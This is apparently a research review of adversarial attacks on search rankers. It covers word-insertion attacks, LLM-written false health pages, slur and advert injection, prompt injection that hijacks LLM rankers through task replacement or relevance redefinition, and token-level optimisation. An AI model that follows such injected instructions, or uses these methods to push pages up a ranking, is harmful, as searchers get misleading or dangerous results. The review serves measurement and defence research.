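*One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reduces the edit to one word. This word, called the query center, is the one whose embedding is closest to the average embedding of the query's words. In the simplest version, the attacker puts it at the start of the document. In the strongest version, the attacker has full access to the victim model, calculates the 20 most influential positions in the document, tries the word in each, and keeps the position that gives the document the highest score.

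The attacks targeted a BERT ranker and monoT5, which each reranked 100 candidates per query for the 43 web queries in the 2019 TREC test set and the 54 in the 2020 set. Karmakar and colleagues also gave PRADA full access to the target model to make the comparison fair.

| Victim | Attack | Targets that rose, 2019 / 2020 (%) | Average rise in places, 2019 / 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | One word at the start | 56.6 / 44.2 | 8.2 / 4.2 |
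| BERT | One word, best position | 91.0 / 87.1 | 13.0 / 9.5 |
| BERT | PRADA | 96.7 / 97.7 | 17.8 / 20.1 |
| monoT5 | One word at the start | 57.5 / 50.2 | 9.2 / 5.6 |
| monoT5 | One word, best position | 65.2 / 59.5 | 11.8 / 8.0 |
| monoT5 | PRADA | 69.8 / 59.6 | 11.6 / 7.4 |

The 91% success rate applies to one ranker, one set of queries, and an attacker who can see inside the model. It includes documents that rose by only one place. An attacker without that access who puts the word at the start succeeds about half the time.

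When any rise in rank counts as success, an attack's success rate needs to be compared with that of a meaningless edit. Wu and colleagues included such a control in their 2022 experiments. Replacing the first 50 words of a web document with random words raised the rank of 65.9% of the targets, but replacing the first 20 words of a passage raised only 9.3%.

Documents ranked 40 to 80 were the easiest to move. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that passages near the top already score close to the maximum, while those at the bottom are too far from the topic for one word to help. The spacing of the scores may also matter, since the target only has to outscore one neighbour to move up.

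### CRAFT and a rerun of the older attacks

Bigdeli and colleagues trained language models to write the added sentence for CRAFT, the attack in *Led to Mislead* (May 2026). To build the training examples, they gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the query, the target and the five top-ranked passages, and had it propose sentences. They inserted these at different positions, had the victim rank the results, and returned the best ones to Qwen3 for up to five rounds of improvement. A sentence could not contain or answer the query, but it had to include at least five key terms from the query and the top passages.

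They then fine-tuned two other models on the strongest examples from 800 queries. In a second stage, the models learned from pairs of sentences, one that had brought the target into the top ten and one that had narrowly failed. For the better model, which is based on Llama, the second stage raised the share of mid-ranked targets that reached the top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%.

Bigdeli and colleagues also reran the older attacks using each attack's published code, which gives the closest thing to a fair comparison. The victim model, MiniLM, reranked 1,000 candidates. For each of 200 MS MARCO queries, they targeted five passages ranked 51 to 100 and the five ranked last.

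| Attack | Tokens added or changed | From 51–100: rose (%) | Top ten (%) | Average rise | From 996–1,000: rose (%) | Top ten (%) | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 13–19 | 59.8 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 74.3 | 0.0 | 75.5 |
| PAT | 6 | 46.8 | 1.4 | −3.3 | 80.1 | 0.1 | 79.6 |
| IDEM | 12–22 | 97.3 | 32.1 | 49.3 | 99.8 | 8.3 | 780.8 |
| EMPRA | 30–33 | 99.4 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 828.5 |
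| CRAFT (Llama) | 20 | 99.4 | 44.5 | 59.7 | 100.0 | 22.2 | 940.5 |

In one example, a passage on employee expenses ranked 72nd for a query about filling out an income tax return. IDEM raised it to 60th, EMPRA to 25th and CRAFT to 4th.

CRAFT's lead over EMPRA is small for targets that start at ranks 51 to 100 and large for those at the bottom. On the 2019 TREC queries, CRAFT brought 79.5% of the mid-ranked targets into the top ten and EMPRA 78.7%. On the MS MARCO test queries, the rates were only 44.5% and 43.5%, probably because of how Bigdeli and colleagues split their data. Of their 1,000 MS MARCO queries, 125 yielded no example strong enough for training, and all 125 went into the test set of 200. The test set therefore has a far larger share of difficult queries than a random sample would.

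The rerun also differs from the original on one result. PAT had raised the lowest passages by 373 places on MiniLM with queries from the 2019 TREC set. In the rerun, on the same victim and all 200 queries from that year, it raised them by an average of 110. The difference may arise because the two teams trained their own copies of the victim, and PAT depends on the quality of that copy.

CRAFT may need more access to the victim model than its description suggests. Bigdeli and colleagues write that the trained model needs no further contact with the victim, but their test procedure inserts several sentences at several positions, ranks every version with the ranking model, and keeps the best. The MiniLM results thus include some trial and error on the victim itself, and an attacker with only one attempt would probably do worse.

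### New documents and borrowed relevance

Some attacks add a document to the list instead of altering one already there. In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write pages with false health advice, using a prompt that included three harmful pages about other questions as examples. The test covered 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other conditions, and each new page competed with up to ten helpful and ten harmful pages written by people. The rankers were monoBERT, monoT5 and two OpenAI embedding models, which work like E5.

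A new page has no original rank, so its rank boost can't be measured. The measure used instead is the share of helpful pages that the generated page outranks. With the most vulnerable ranker for each question set, this share was 96.4% on the COVID-19 questions and 97.2% on the others. The examples in the prompt contributed little. When GPT-4o was asked to argue for the false answer without examples, its pages outranked up to 99.2% of the helpful ones. These rankers seem to favour a fluent page written directly for the question, whether or not its advice is correct. Each pool held at most 20 pages plus the new one, all about the same question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the page would be retrieved in a first search through millions of documents.

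Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested two cruder methods on rerankers that score each passage alone. One inserts the query into an unrelated passage or a string of random words. The other inserts an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement or a slur, into the passage the ranker scores highest. Each cell in the table gives two success rates, first the percentage of attacks that reached first place among 100 candidates and then the percentage that reached the top five.

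| Reranker | Query three times at the start of an unrelated passage | Query three times at the start of random words | Unrelated sentence at the end of the top passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 24.7 / 50.9 | 20.2 / 48.0 | 6.8 / 92.6 |
| monoT5-base | 29.3 / 61.2 | 32.8 / 65.6 | 16.7 / 96.9 |
| monoT5-large | 27.2 / 57.1 | 39.0 / 72.8 | 1.4 / 88.0 |
| RankT5 | 15.7 / 42.5 | 23.3 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 97.3 |

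Three of the four rerankers were more vulnerable to random words than to a coherent passage on another topic. The larger monoT5, with more than three times as many parameters as the smaller one, was more vulnerable to the random words but less vulnerable to the other two edits.

In the last column, the passage was already the ranker's top result before the edit, so a place in the top five means only that the unrelated sentence did little damage. To reach first place, the edited copy would normally have to outrank the original. The attack is still dangerous, because an attacker can put any message in front of readers by attaching it to text that ranks well. The attacker can also generate that text. When GPT-4o wrote a relevant passage of about 200 words and Tamber and Lin put an unrelated sentence in front of it, RankT5 ranked the result first in 56.1% of cases. With most of the rerankers,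 passages with hateful sentences ranked no lower than those with harmless ones. RankT5 kept 90.3% of the passages with a hateful sentence in its top five, compared with 81.0% of those with a random sentence of similar length.

### Why these studies leave out Kendall's tau

None of these seven studies scores its attacks with a rank correlation, though some use such measures for other purposes. Liu and colleagues use Kendall's tau to check whether their human judges agreed about fluency. The PAT and IDEM papers use rank-biased overlap (RBO) to measure how closely the copy imitates the victim. PAT's copy of MiniLM reached an RBO of 0.66 (at *p* = 0.7) and shared 77% of its top ten with the original.

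| Attack | Where the target starts | Length of list | What counts as success | Other measures of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 11–100 | 100 | Any rise | None |
| PAT | Last five | 1,000 | Any rise | Average rise; entry into the top 20, 50, 100 and 500 |
| IDEM | 51–100 or last five | 1,000 | Any rise | Average rise; entry into the top 10 and 50 |
| One word | 11–100 | 100 | Any rise | Average rise; success by starting place |
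| CRAFT | 51–100 or last five | 1,000 | Any rise | Average rise; entry into the top 10 and 50 |
| Few-shot documents | New document | Up to 20, plus the new one | Share of helpful pages outranked | None |
| Content injection | New passage | 100 for rerankers | First place or top five | None |

The choice makes sense because moving one document can't raise the Kendall distance above 2/*n* if the ranker scores each document alone. In a list of 1,000, τ therefore stays at or above 0.996 however far the document moves. CRAFT's average climb of 940 places from the bottom gives a τ of 0.9962, while the 13 places that one word gained in a list of 100 give 0.9948, so the one-word edit would count as more disruptive by this measure.

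τ is even less informative for a new document, since τ over the documents in both rankings is 1 whether the new document ranks first or last.

RankZephyr, a listwise ranker built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, is the one exception among the victim models. Bigdeli and colleagues also tested CRAFT on it. Success rates and rank boosts depend only on the target passage's rank, so they miss any reordering of the other passages. Computing τ without the target would have captured this reordering.

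### Starting place and list length

Single-document measures depend on where the target begins, since a passage in last place cannot fall. In the rerun, PAT raised 80.1% of the bottom passages but only 46.8% of those from places 51 to 100, which it lowered on average. The bottom passages rose about 80 places, to around place 918, where no searcher would look. Only 0.4% of them reached the top 50, compared with 17.2% of the passages from places 51 to 100, yet success rate alone makes PAT appear far more effective on the bottom passages.

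The average rise is also limited by where the targets start. A target from places 51 to 100 can climb about 75 places on average, and one from the bottom five can climb 997. CRAFT raised the mid-ranked targets by an average of 60 places, to about place 16, and the bottom targets by 940, to about place 58. The bottom group's average rise was about sixteen times larger, even though that group finished lower. Dividing each rise by the largest possible rise gives 0.80 for the mid-ranked targets and 0.94 for the bottom ones, so the bottom group still scores higher.

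Comparing victims raises a further difficulty. Bigdeli and colleagues chose all targets from MiniLM's ranking and then tried the edited passages on four other rankers. These are the results for CRAFT's Llama version and the targets that MiniLM had placed between 51 and 100:

| Victim | Rose (%) | Top ten (%) | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 99.4 | 44.5 | 59.7 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 97.6 | 43.1 | 113.5 |
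| ELECTRA | 97.7 | 43.1 | 100.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 98.5 | 27.6 | 129.1 |
| RankZephyr | 88.7 | 19.0 | 37.9 |

Qwen3-Embedding looks like the weakest ranker by average rise but the second strongest by how often targets entered the top ten. An average rise above 99 means that some targets started outside the top 100. Bigdeli and colleagues note that the other rankers had placed some of these passages much lower than MiniLM did, which left more room to climb. RankZephyr has the lowest value in every column, so the evidence that it resisted these particular edits is more consistent. But CRAFT had learned from MiniLM's outputs, and an attack trained on RankZephyr might do better against it.

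Entry into the top ten is the measure closest to what searchers see, but it gives full credit for a move from place 11 to place 10 and none for a move from 1,000 to 11.

### Do the edits stay fluent and keep the meaning?

Most of these studies also check that the edited text is still readable, because nonsense is easy to filter out and useless to the attacker. The most common fluency check is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a text, so lower values mean more predictable writing. Bigdeli and colleagues calculated perplexity with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and also used a grammar checker and a classifier that scores how acceptable the sentences are, from 0 to 1.

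| Text | Perplexity | Grammar issues per text | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 45.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 118.4 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| PAT | 54.7 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| IDEM | 43.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | 40.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT (Llama) | 42.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

EMPRA's passages had lower perplexity than the originals but nearly twice as many grammar issues, and a spam detector flagged them more often. Low perplexity alone is therefore weak evidence that an edit will go unnoticed. CRAFT's passages scored close to the originals on all three checks.

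PRADA did better in its first tests. In 2022, three human judges rated the grammar of its altered web documents 3.23 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for the originals. They took 85% of the altered documents for untouched text, compared with 88% of the originals and only 6% of keyword-stuffed documents. Text length probably explains much of the difference between these results and the later ones, because a dozen odd synonyms are harder to notice in a 1,129-word web document than in a 58-word passage.

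For PAT, the judges accepted 70% of the passages with a trigger as normal, compared with 10% of those with the query in front. Automatic spam detection separated the two less clearly. At a lenient threshold it caught 4% of the passages with a trigger and 28% of those with the query in front, but at the strictest threshold it caught 86% and 98%. The strictest threshold would also flag more unmanipulated pages.

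Whether an edit keeps the meaning is harder to measure. The usual method compares embeddings of the original and edited texts, with a score of 1 for identical texts. PRADA's web documents scored 0.95 and the one-word edits about 0.97. A high score is weak evidence that the meaning survived, because web documents whose first 50 words had been replaced with random words still scored 0.91. Inserting the word "not" would also reverse a claim while leaving most of a passage's wording intact. Human judges were more critical than the embeddings, giving PRADA's documents an average of 1.37 on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the original) to 2 (fully consistent with it).

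IDEM, EMPRA and CRAFT avoid part of the problem by adding text without changing the original. The author's message remains, although the new sentence may distract from or contradict it.

A generated page has no original to compare with, so Bigdeli and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each page argued for the false answer. Of the pages that GPT-4o had written from examples, 85.2% did so for the general health questions and 67.9% for the COVID-19 questions. When a smaller DeepSeek model wrote the pages, the share for COVID-19 fell to 31.1%. Its pages still outranked more than 94% of the helpful ones with every ranker, which made this one of the most successful attacks in the study by rank.

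## Experiments on language models used as rankers

Attacks on BERT-type rerankers make a document look more relevant than it is. Prompt injection instead exploits the fact that language models are trained to follow instructions. It is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions and the candidate documents as one stream of text.

### Two ways to take over a ranking decision

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of injected instruction. Task replacement tells the model to stop judging relevance and do a simpler job whose answer is always the target document. Relevance redefinition keeps the ranking task but tells the model that some feature found only in the target document matters more than its content. In the wine-stain example, the spray company could add a code word to its page, then tell the model either to name the page with the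 code word or to treat that page as the most relevant.

For task replacement, the attacker must request an answer in the ranker's output format, such as the letter A or B, and so must know or guess how the ranker works. Relevance redefinition works unchanged whether the model compares pairs, picks from a set or sorts a list. According to Qian and colleagues, both attacks work because the model doesn't reliably separate document text from the operator's instructions, and doesn't reliably follow those instructions when the two conflict.

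### Success rates in pairs, sets and lists

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats these experiments and extends them to more models. In both studies, the model first judges unedited passages from the TREC web queries of 2019 and 2020. It chooses between two passages, picks the best of four, or ranks four. The researchers then insert the instruction into a passage that the model did not choose and run the prompt again. The attack succeeds if the edited passage now comes first.

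Each combination of model, format, attack and query set had 4,096 trials. These are the success rates in percent that Yin and colleagues measured on the 2019 queries, with the instruction at the end of the passage:

| Model | Pairs, task replaced | Pairs, relevance redefined | Sets, task replaced | Sets, relevance redefined | Lists, relevance redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6 | 3.3 | 73.0 | 70.6 | 18.1 |
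| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 8.0 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 | 70.9 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 | No valid lists |

For Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, every success rate is above 97%. Success generally rises with model size, as Qian and colleagues had found, but not steadily. Relevance redefinition succeeded in 75.3% of pairs for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, compared with 3.3% for the next size up.

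The table leaves out task replacement in lists because the original prompt for that condition had an error that produced invalid answers. Yin and colleagues corrected it after consulting Qian and colleagues, but excluded the condition from their later comparisons. In pairs and sets, the two studies differ by less than six percentage points on average. The largest gaps are for the smaller Qwen models. For Qwen3-8B with redefined relevance, Qian and colleagues measured 26.8% in pairs and 61.7% in sets, while Yin and colleagues measured 8.0% and 83.8%. Both studies used the same model, attack and queries, and Yin and colleagues suspect that differences in the software environment caused the gap.

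The three formats also have different chance levels. A model that answered at random would put the edited passage first in half of the pairs but in only a quarter of the sets and lists. Qwen3-1.7B's 18.1% in lists is below chance, and the same rate in pairs would be much further below it. The rates count only valid answers. When Llama-3.3-70B sorted lists under the corrected task-replacement prompt, it gave 2,919 valid answers and the attack succeeded in 1,595 of them, which is 54.6% of the valid answers but 38.9% of all trials.

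The position of the inserted instruction matters more than Qian and colleagues concluded from a smaller test. In pairwise comparisons, Qwen3-32B chose the edited passage 95.4% of the time when an instruction redefining relevance came at the end of the passage, and 57.9% of the time when it came at the beginning.

### The effect on a full ranking

To measure the harm to searchers, both studies also tested attacks on complete rankings. Yin and colleagues took the top 100 BM25 candidates for each 2019 query and had each model rerank them by repeatedly picking the best of four. They inserted the instruction into every candidate that human assessors had graded 0 and left the relevant documents unchanged. The last column averages the results across both attacks and both placements.

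| Ranker | nDCG@10, clean | nDCG@10, worst attack | nDCG@10, average of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.7286 | 0.0741 | 0.1436 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7366 | 0.0964 | 0.1489 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.7195 | 0.0899 | 0.1728 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.6725 | 0.2833 | 0.4057 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.5498 | 0.1255 | 0.2487 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.6949 | 0.6910 | 0.6995 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2329 | 0.2293 | 0.2344 |
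| BM25 alone | 0.5058 | – | – |

Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.7286 to 0.0741 when the instruction replaced the task and came at the end of each passage. BM25 alone would have done far better. Qian and colleagues had found a similar drop with the older Llama-3-70B, from 0.698 to 0.019 on the 2020 queries.

Larger models lost more nDCG@10 under attack, partly because their clean scores were higher. The pattern remains when the loss is divided by the clean score. On average, the attacks reduced nDCG@10 by 80% for Llama-3.3-70B, 55% for Qwen3-0.6B and 40% for Gemma-3-4B.

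Gemma-3-1B's score did not drop under attack, but its clean score was already less than half of BM25's. Yin and colleagues attribute the low clean score to the model's failure to produce valid output. The model was therefore not working as a ranker before the attack, and a table that listed only losses would misleadingly place it among the most robust models.

Flan-T5 ranks well and hardly reacts to the instructions. It is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. The other models in the table process text from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design protects Flan-T5, but the model also differs from the others in its training and age, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Resistance to instructions also doesn't imply resistance to other edits. The monoT5 rerankers belong to the same wider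 family, and Tamber and Lin raised random words into their top five by repeating the query.

### High success with little lost relevance

An attack can succeed almost every time and still reduce the relevance of the ranking only slightly. Yin and colleagues found higher success rates on DBpedia, a collection of short entries about people, places and things, than on the web queries, but nDCG@10 fell much less on DBpedia. Flan-T5-XL chose the edited passage in about 5% of sets, and its nDCG@10 stayed the same or rose slightly.

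The two measures differ because an attack counts as a success whenever the model changes its choice. If the model switches from one useless passage to another, the attack still counts as a full success, although the searcher's results are no worse. The edited passage may even be the better one, since the researchers edit whichever passage the model rejected. The trials also draw passages from different relevance grades to form clear contrasts, while a real candidate list may contain mostly useless documents.

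At the other extreme, the full-ranking test assumes an attacker who knows which candidates are irrelevant and can edit all of them, conditions that Yin and colleagues call unlikely in practice. An attacker who controls only one page can do much less harm. Suppose the top ten documents are equally good and an irrelevant page moves to first place. If the others keep their order, nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.78. If only the first document was relevant, it falls to 0.63. The drop of 0.65 for Llama-3.3-70B measures the harm when attackers control most of the list.

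This is one of the few attack designs in which Kendall's τ could be informative, because so many documents change. Suppose a list of 100 documents ranks 20 relevant ones above 80 irrelevant ones, and an attack puts the irrelevant group first without changing the order within either group. Then 1,600 of the 4,950 document pairs would be discordant, giving a KT of 0.32 and a τ of 0.35. The top ten would contain no relevant documents, so nDCG@10 would be 0. Neither study reports τ for its attacked rankings.

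Qian and colleagues also ran a small test closer to an ordinary attack. For each of ten queries, they took ten web pages from Google, had Llama-3 models rank each set by comparing pages in pairs, and added an instruction to the end of the last-ranked page. That page shifted by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.8 to 2.3 places with the 70-billion-parameter model, depending on the wording of the ranking prompt. The larger model was therefore more robust, unlike in the main experiments. Page length may explain part of the weaker effect, because Yin and colleagues generally found lower success rates in collections with longer documents, but it doesn't explain why the order of the two models changed.

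### Resistance in newer models

The finding that stronger models are easier to hijack comes mostly from open models released by 2025, plus GPT-4.1-mini. Results for newer proprietary models point the other way. *E-GEO* (2025) inserted an instruction into product listings for 200 queries and measured how far each listing moved:

| Reranker | Average change in rank (positive means higher) |
|---|---|
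| GPT-5 | −3.89 |
| Claude | −3.92 |
| Gemini | −3.27 |
| DeepSeek | −0.29 |
| Llama | +0.39 |

With GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, the instruction moved the seller down more than three places. It moved the seller up only with Llama, by less than half a place. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) likewise found GPT-5.4 much more resistant than several other models to instructions hidden in scientific papers, although the models scored the papers rather than ranking them. Developers have probably trained newer models to ignore commands inside documents. A 99% success rate from 2025 therefore applies to a particular model and wording, and would be a poor forecast for a current commercial ranker.

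### Optimised text instead of commands

A filter can look for text that reads like a command. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, tried to avoid this with Rank Anything First (RAF), which adds up to 30 tokens of ordinary-sounding text to a product description. RAF needs full access to the model and builds the text one token at a time:

1. It calculates which tokens would most increase the probability that the model names the target product first, while also favouring tokens that read naturally. It keeps the best 512.
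2. It tests each of these exactly and combines the two goals into one score. Natural wording gets more weight where the language model is confident about what should come next, and promotion gets more weight where many continuations would be plausible.
3. It draws a token at random, with better-scoring tokens more likely, and repeats the process until the choice settles. Then it moves to the next position.

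Xing and colleagues tested RAF on books, cameras and coffee machines with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They shuffled the products before each run and averaged ten runs per product. The target's average rank ranged from 2.36 to 5.33, depending on the model and category. They take 5.5, the midpoint of a list of ten, as the average rank without an attack.

The baseline of 5.5 is an assumption. One of the paper's examples gives a product the rank 11, perhaps because the model left it out of its answer. If omitted products count as eleventh, the true average without an attack would be above 5.5. Text optimised only for fluency is a better baseline. On Llama-3.1-8B, it left the target at an average rank of 5.81, compared with 5.01 for text optimised only for rank and 3.69 for the full method. The full method therefore raised the target about two places higher than fluent text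 alone.

Text written for Llama-3.1-8B worked almost as well on three other small models, where the cameras' average ranks were between 3.32 and 3.92. On GPT-5.1 the average rank was 5.76, close to the 5.81 that the fluent control text reached on Llama. Xing and colleagues therefore do not claim that RAF works reliably on closed models.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found a much weaker effect in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, even with full access to the model. They optimised RAF against Qwen3-8B and used the same model as a listwise reranker for ten Amazon products. When they edited the product in last place and held the candidate list fixed, RAF moved it from tenth to about 9.3 on average, while a plain injected instruction, which is easier to notice than RAF's text, moved it to about 3.8. The two studies used different products, models and starting positions, and a product that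 the model has already ranked last is harder to promote than one chosen without regard to rank.

### Changing only the input order

A language-model ranker can also change a document's rank even when nobody has edited the document. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) gave a reranker the same 25 items in 50 different orders. Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B, which they had fine-tuned to recommend films from a user's viewing history. In each of 300 lists, they tracked one target item that the user had not gone on to choose.

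On average, the best of the 50 orders placed the target 3.34 places higher than its mean place over all 50. At least one order put the target in the top five in 27.3% of cases, but this includes targets whose mean place was already in the top five. In 12.0% of cases, reordering brought the target into the top five from a mean place outside it. That share was 2.3% with one random order instead of the best of 50.

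Targets ranked highest when they were placed a little before the middle of the prompt and lowest when they were at the beginning or end. Their average rank differed by about three places between the best and worst positions. Zhang and colleagues tried five prompts that told the model to ignore the order, but none helped. A favourable position raised the target by 1.86 places, compared with 0.33 for adding the user's favourite genre to its description.

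Few page authors can choose the order in which a reranker receives its candidates. Zhang and colleagues consider a shared reranking service whose clients submit the list themselves. However, sensitivity to order also introduces error when researchers measure the effect of edits. This sensitivity was larger in other domains, where reordering alone moved 29.7% of fashion items and 48.0% of books from outside the top five into it.

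Zhang and colleagues calculated the average Kendall's τ between rankings of the same items in different input orders, for eight models in three domains. The reordering attack could promote more targets when this τ was lower. The correlation was −0.97 across the 24 model-domain combinations, and −0.78 after allowing for differences between domains. They did not test whether τ also predicts vulnerability to edited text.

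### The clean-rerun baseline

Frohmann and colleagues measured the same instability for passage reranking. Their index, τ-PSI, is the average of (1 − τ)/2 over pairs of runs with shuffled input. It equals the average KT when there are no ties. The next table compares this instability with 2/*n*, the largest KT that moving a single document can produce.

| Ranker | Documents | KT between clean runs in different orders | Largest KT from moving one document |
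|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, films | 25 | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| Zhang and colleagues, fashion | 25 | 0.170 | 0.080 |
| Zhang and colleagues, books | 25 | 0.219 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-4B after consistency training | 100 | 0.083 | 0.020 |
| jina-reranker-v3 | 100 | 0.177 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-4B without training for the task | 100 | 0.298 | 0.020 |

For the untrained Qwen3-4B, shuffling the input changes the ranking about fifteen times as much as moving the last document to first place would, and almost as much as the hypothetical attack that put 80 irrelevant documents above 20 relevant ones. A KT of 0.3 between a clean and an attacked list could therefore result from a severe attack or from shuffling the input without any attack.

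Keeping the input order fixed removes only part of the noise. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) had a model repeatedly judge a relevant document in groups of ten. The variance of its yes-or-no judgements was 0.062 when the documents and their order stayed the same, 0.103 when the order changed, and 0.113 when the other documents changed too. More than half of the variance therefore came from the model's random sampling. Turning off random sampling may not remove all the remaining noise, since Frohmann and colleagues note that identical text can receive different scores when the hardware processes it in different batches.

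Researchers need to compare KT between the clean and attacked lists with KT between clean reruns. If jina-reranker-v3 had a KT of 0.177 between clean reruns, and an edit reliably moved the last of 100 documents to the top without disturbing the others, KT would rise to 0.197, with only 0.02 due to the attack. A study would need many queries or runs to detect that difference, although the attack would be obvious immediately from the target's own rank.

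A baseline from clean runs alone can still mislead, because an attack may also make the ranker more or less consistent. Take one pair of documents, and let *p* be the probability that the first ranks above the second in a clean run and *q* the same probability in an attacked run. Two independent clean runs disagree about the pair with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two attacked runs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and a clean and an attacked run with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)². Over the whole list,

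$$\mathrm{KT}_{clean,attacked}-\frac{\mathrm{KT}_{clean,clean}+\mathrm{KT}_{attacked,attacked}}{2}=\text{average of }(p-q)^2\text{ over all pairs}$$

Suppose the ranker orders A and C at random on the clean list, and the edit makes it place C above A every time. Two clean runs differ half the time, as do a clean run and an attacked run, so subtracting the clean baseline alone gives zero. Two attacked runs never differ, so averaging the clean and attacked baselines gives 0.25. The score is then 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which equals (0.5 − 1)², the squared change in the probability that C ranks above A. If the ranker always returns the same order for the same documents, the formula reduces to ordinary KT. τ computed without the target document needs the same correction.

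The reruns have to match the attacked runs in everything except the manipulation, including the number of comparisons. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, simulated a pairwise ranker with 30 items. When each run used a random 20% of the pairs, τ between two runs was about 0.55, although the individual comparisons were as good as in a run that used every pair. They also had three small language models set priorities for housing applicants and emergency patients. Llama's answers contained the fewest contradictions within a run, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but its rankings were never the most consistent between runs. Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs, although its answers had the most contradictions in three of the four datasets. Having few contradictions within a run therefore does not guarantee that a rerun would produce the same ranking.

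Scores other than KT also need the baseline. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system that suggests rare diseases for a patient, contains components that run after the ranking step and cannot affect it. In a test with 624 patients, the share with the correct disease in first place still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points when one of these components was removed, because each test called the language model again. *E-GEO* handled this by repeating both the original and the edited ranking under each new setting and calculating every rank boost from its own matched baseline. The boosts for individual queries then correlated at 0.66 to 0.92 between reruns.

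Attacks that try many edits and keep the best one need a stricter control. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, targets whose text was unchanged entered the top five in 2.3% of cases with one random order and in 10.3% with the best of 20. If an attacker tests 20 versions of a page on an equally unstable ranker, part of the apparent success may be luck. Testing the winning version again in fresh runs removes that advantage.

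### Rank correlations for edited documents

Few studies report τ or RBO for language-model rankers under attack. The closest is *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which measures robustness to added dates with Kendall's τ for each query. Seven models each reranked 100 passages per query. Fang and colleagues then put an invented publication date in front of every passage, from 1926 for the first to 2025 for the last, and had each model rerank the list again. Since all 100 passages changed, the ceiling for single-document attacks doesn't apply.

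Passages moved by an average of 1.8 places with GPT-4o on the 2021 queries, and 5.3 places with Llama-3-8B on the 2022 queries. These averages limit τ, because the number of discordant pairs is at least half the total number of places moved and at most that total. For lists of 100, average τ must be between 0.93 and 0.96 for GPT-4o, and between 0.79 and 0.89 for Llama. In each model family with two sizes, passages moved less with the larger model.

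The second ranking started from the output of the first, so the input order changed along with the dates. Some of the movement may come from reranking an already reranked list, and a second pass without dates would measure how much. The top ten became up to 4.8 years newer on average, but the passages first ranked there had been given the ten oldest dates, so any passage that entered from below, even by chance, would have made the top ten newer. Places 11 to 20 also became newer with most models, which is better evidence of a preference for recent dates because they could have become older instead.

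Fang and colleagues also compared pairs of passages with the same human relevance grade. They dated the passage that the model preferred 1980 and the other 2025, without changing their order. Up to 25% of preferences reversed on average, depending on the model and relevance grade. Equally relevant passages are the most likely to change places for any reason, so the natural control would be to give both passages the same date and count the reversals.

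## Attacks on live services and complete search pipelines

In laboratory experiments, researchers have the whole candidate list and can rank it before and after an edit. A live service shows only the top results, usually without scores, and limits how many queries a user can send. Sellers also add and remove products and engineers update the ranker, so a page's rank can change for reasons unrelated to any edit.

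These limits affect the measurements as well as the attacks. If a service shows 50 results, a page that climbs from place 400 to place 60 appears not to have moved. Researchers also seldom have a clean list for comparison, because once the edited page is in the index, nobody outside the company can rank the original version under the same conditions. Comparing against a list saved a week earlier mixes the effect of the edit with everything else that changed that week. The nearest substitute for a control is to track similar, unedited pages over the same period.

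### Reordering an image search

*Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attack on a live ranker in which the attacker optimizes a rank correlation. The researchers tested this order attack on JD SnapShop, a service of the Chinese online retailer JD that returns the 50 products most similar to an uploaded picture. The attack edits the query picture, not the products, so it is less threatening than an edited document. A shopper would have to search with a picture the attacker had prepared, perhaps one taken from a fraudulent web page.

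The attacker picks *k* products from the top results and chooses an order for them. The attacker then aims to edit the query picture so that it looks the same as the original but returns the products in the chosen order. Kendall's τ between the chosen order and the actual order measures success, so a high τ means that the attack worked, unlike in a comparison of clean and attacked lists.

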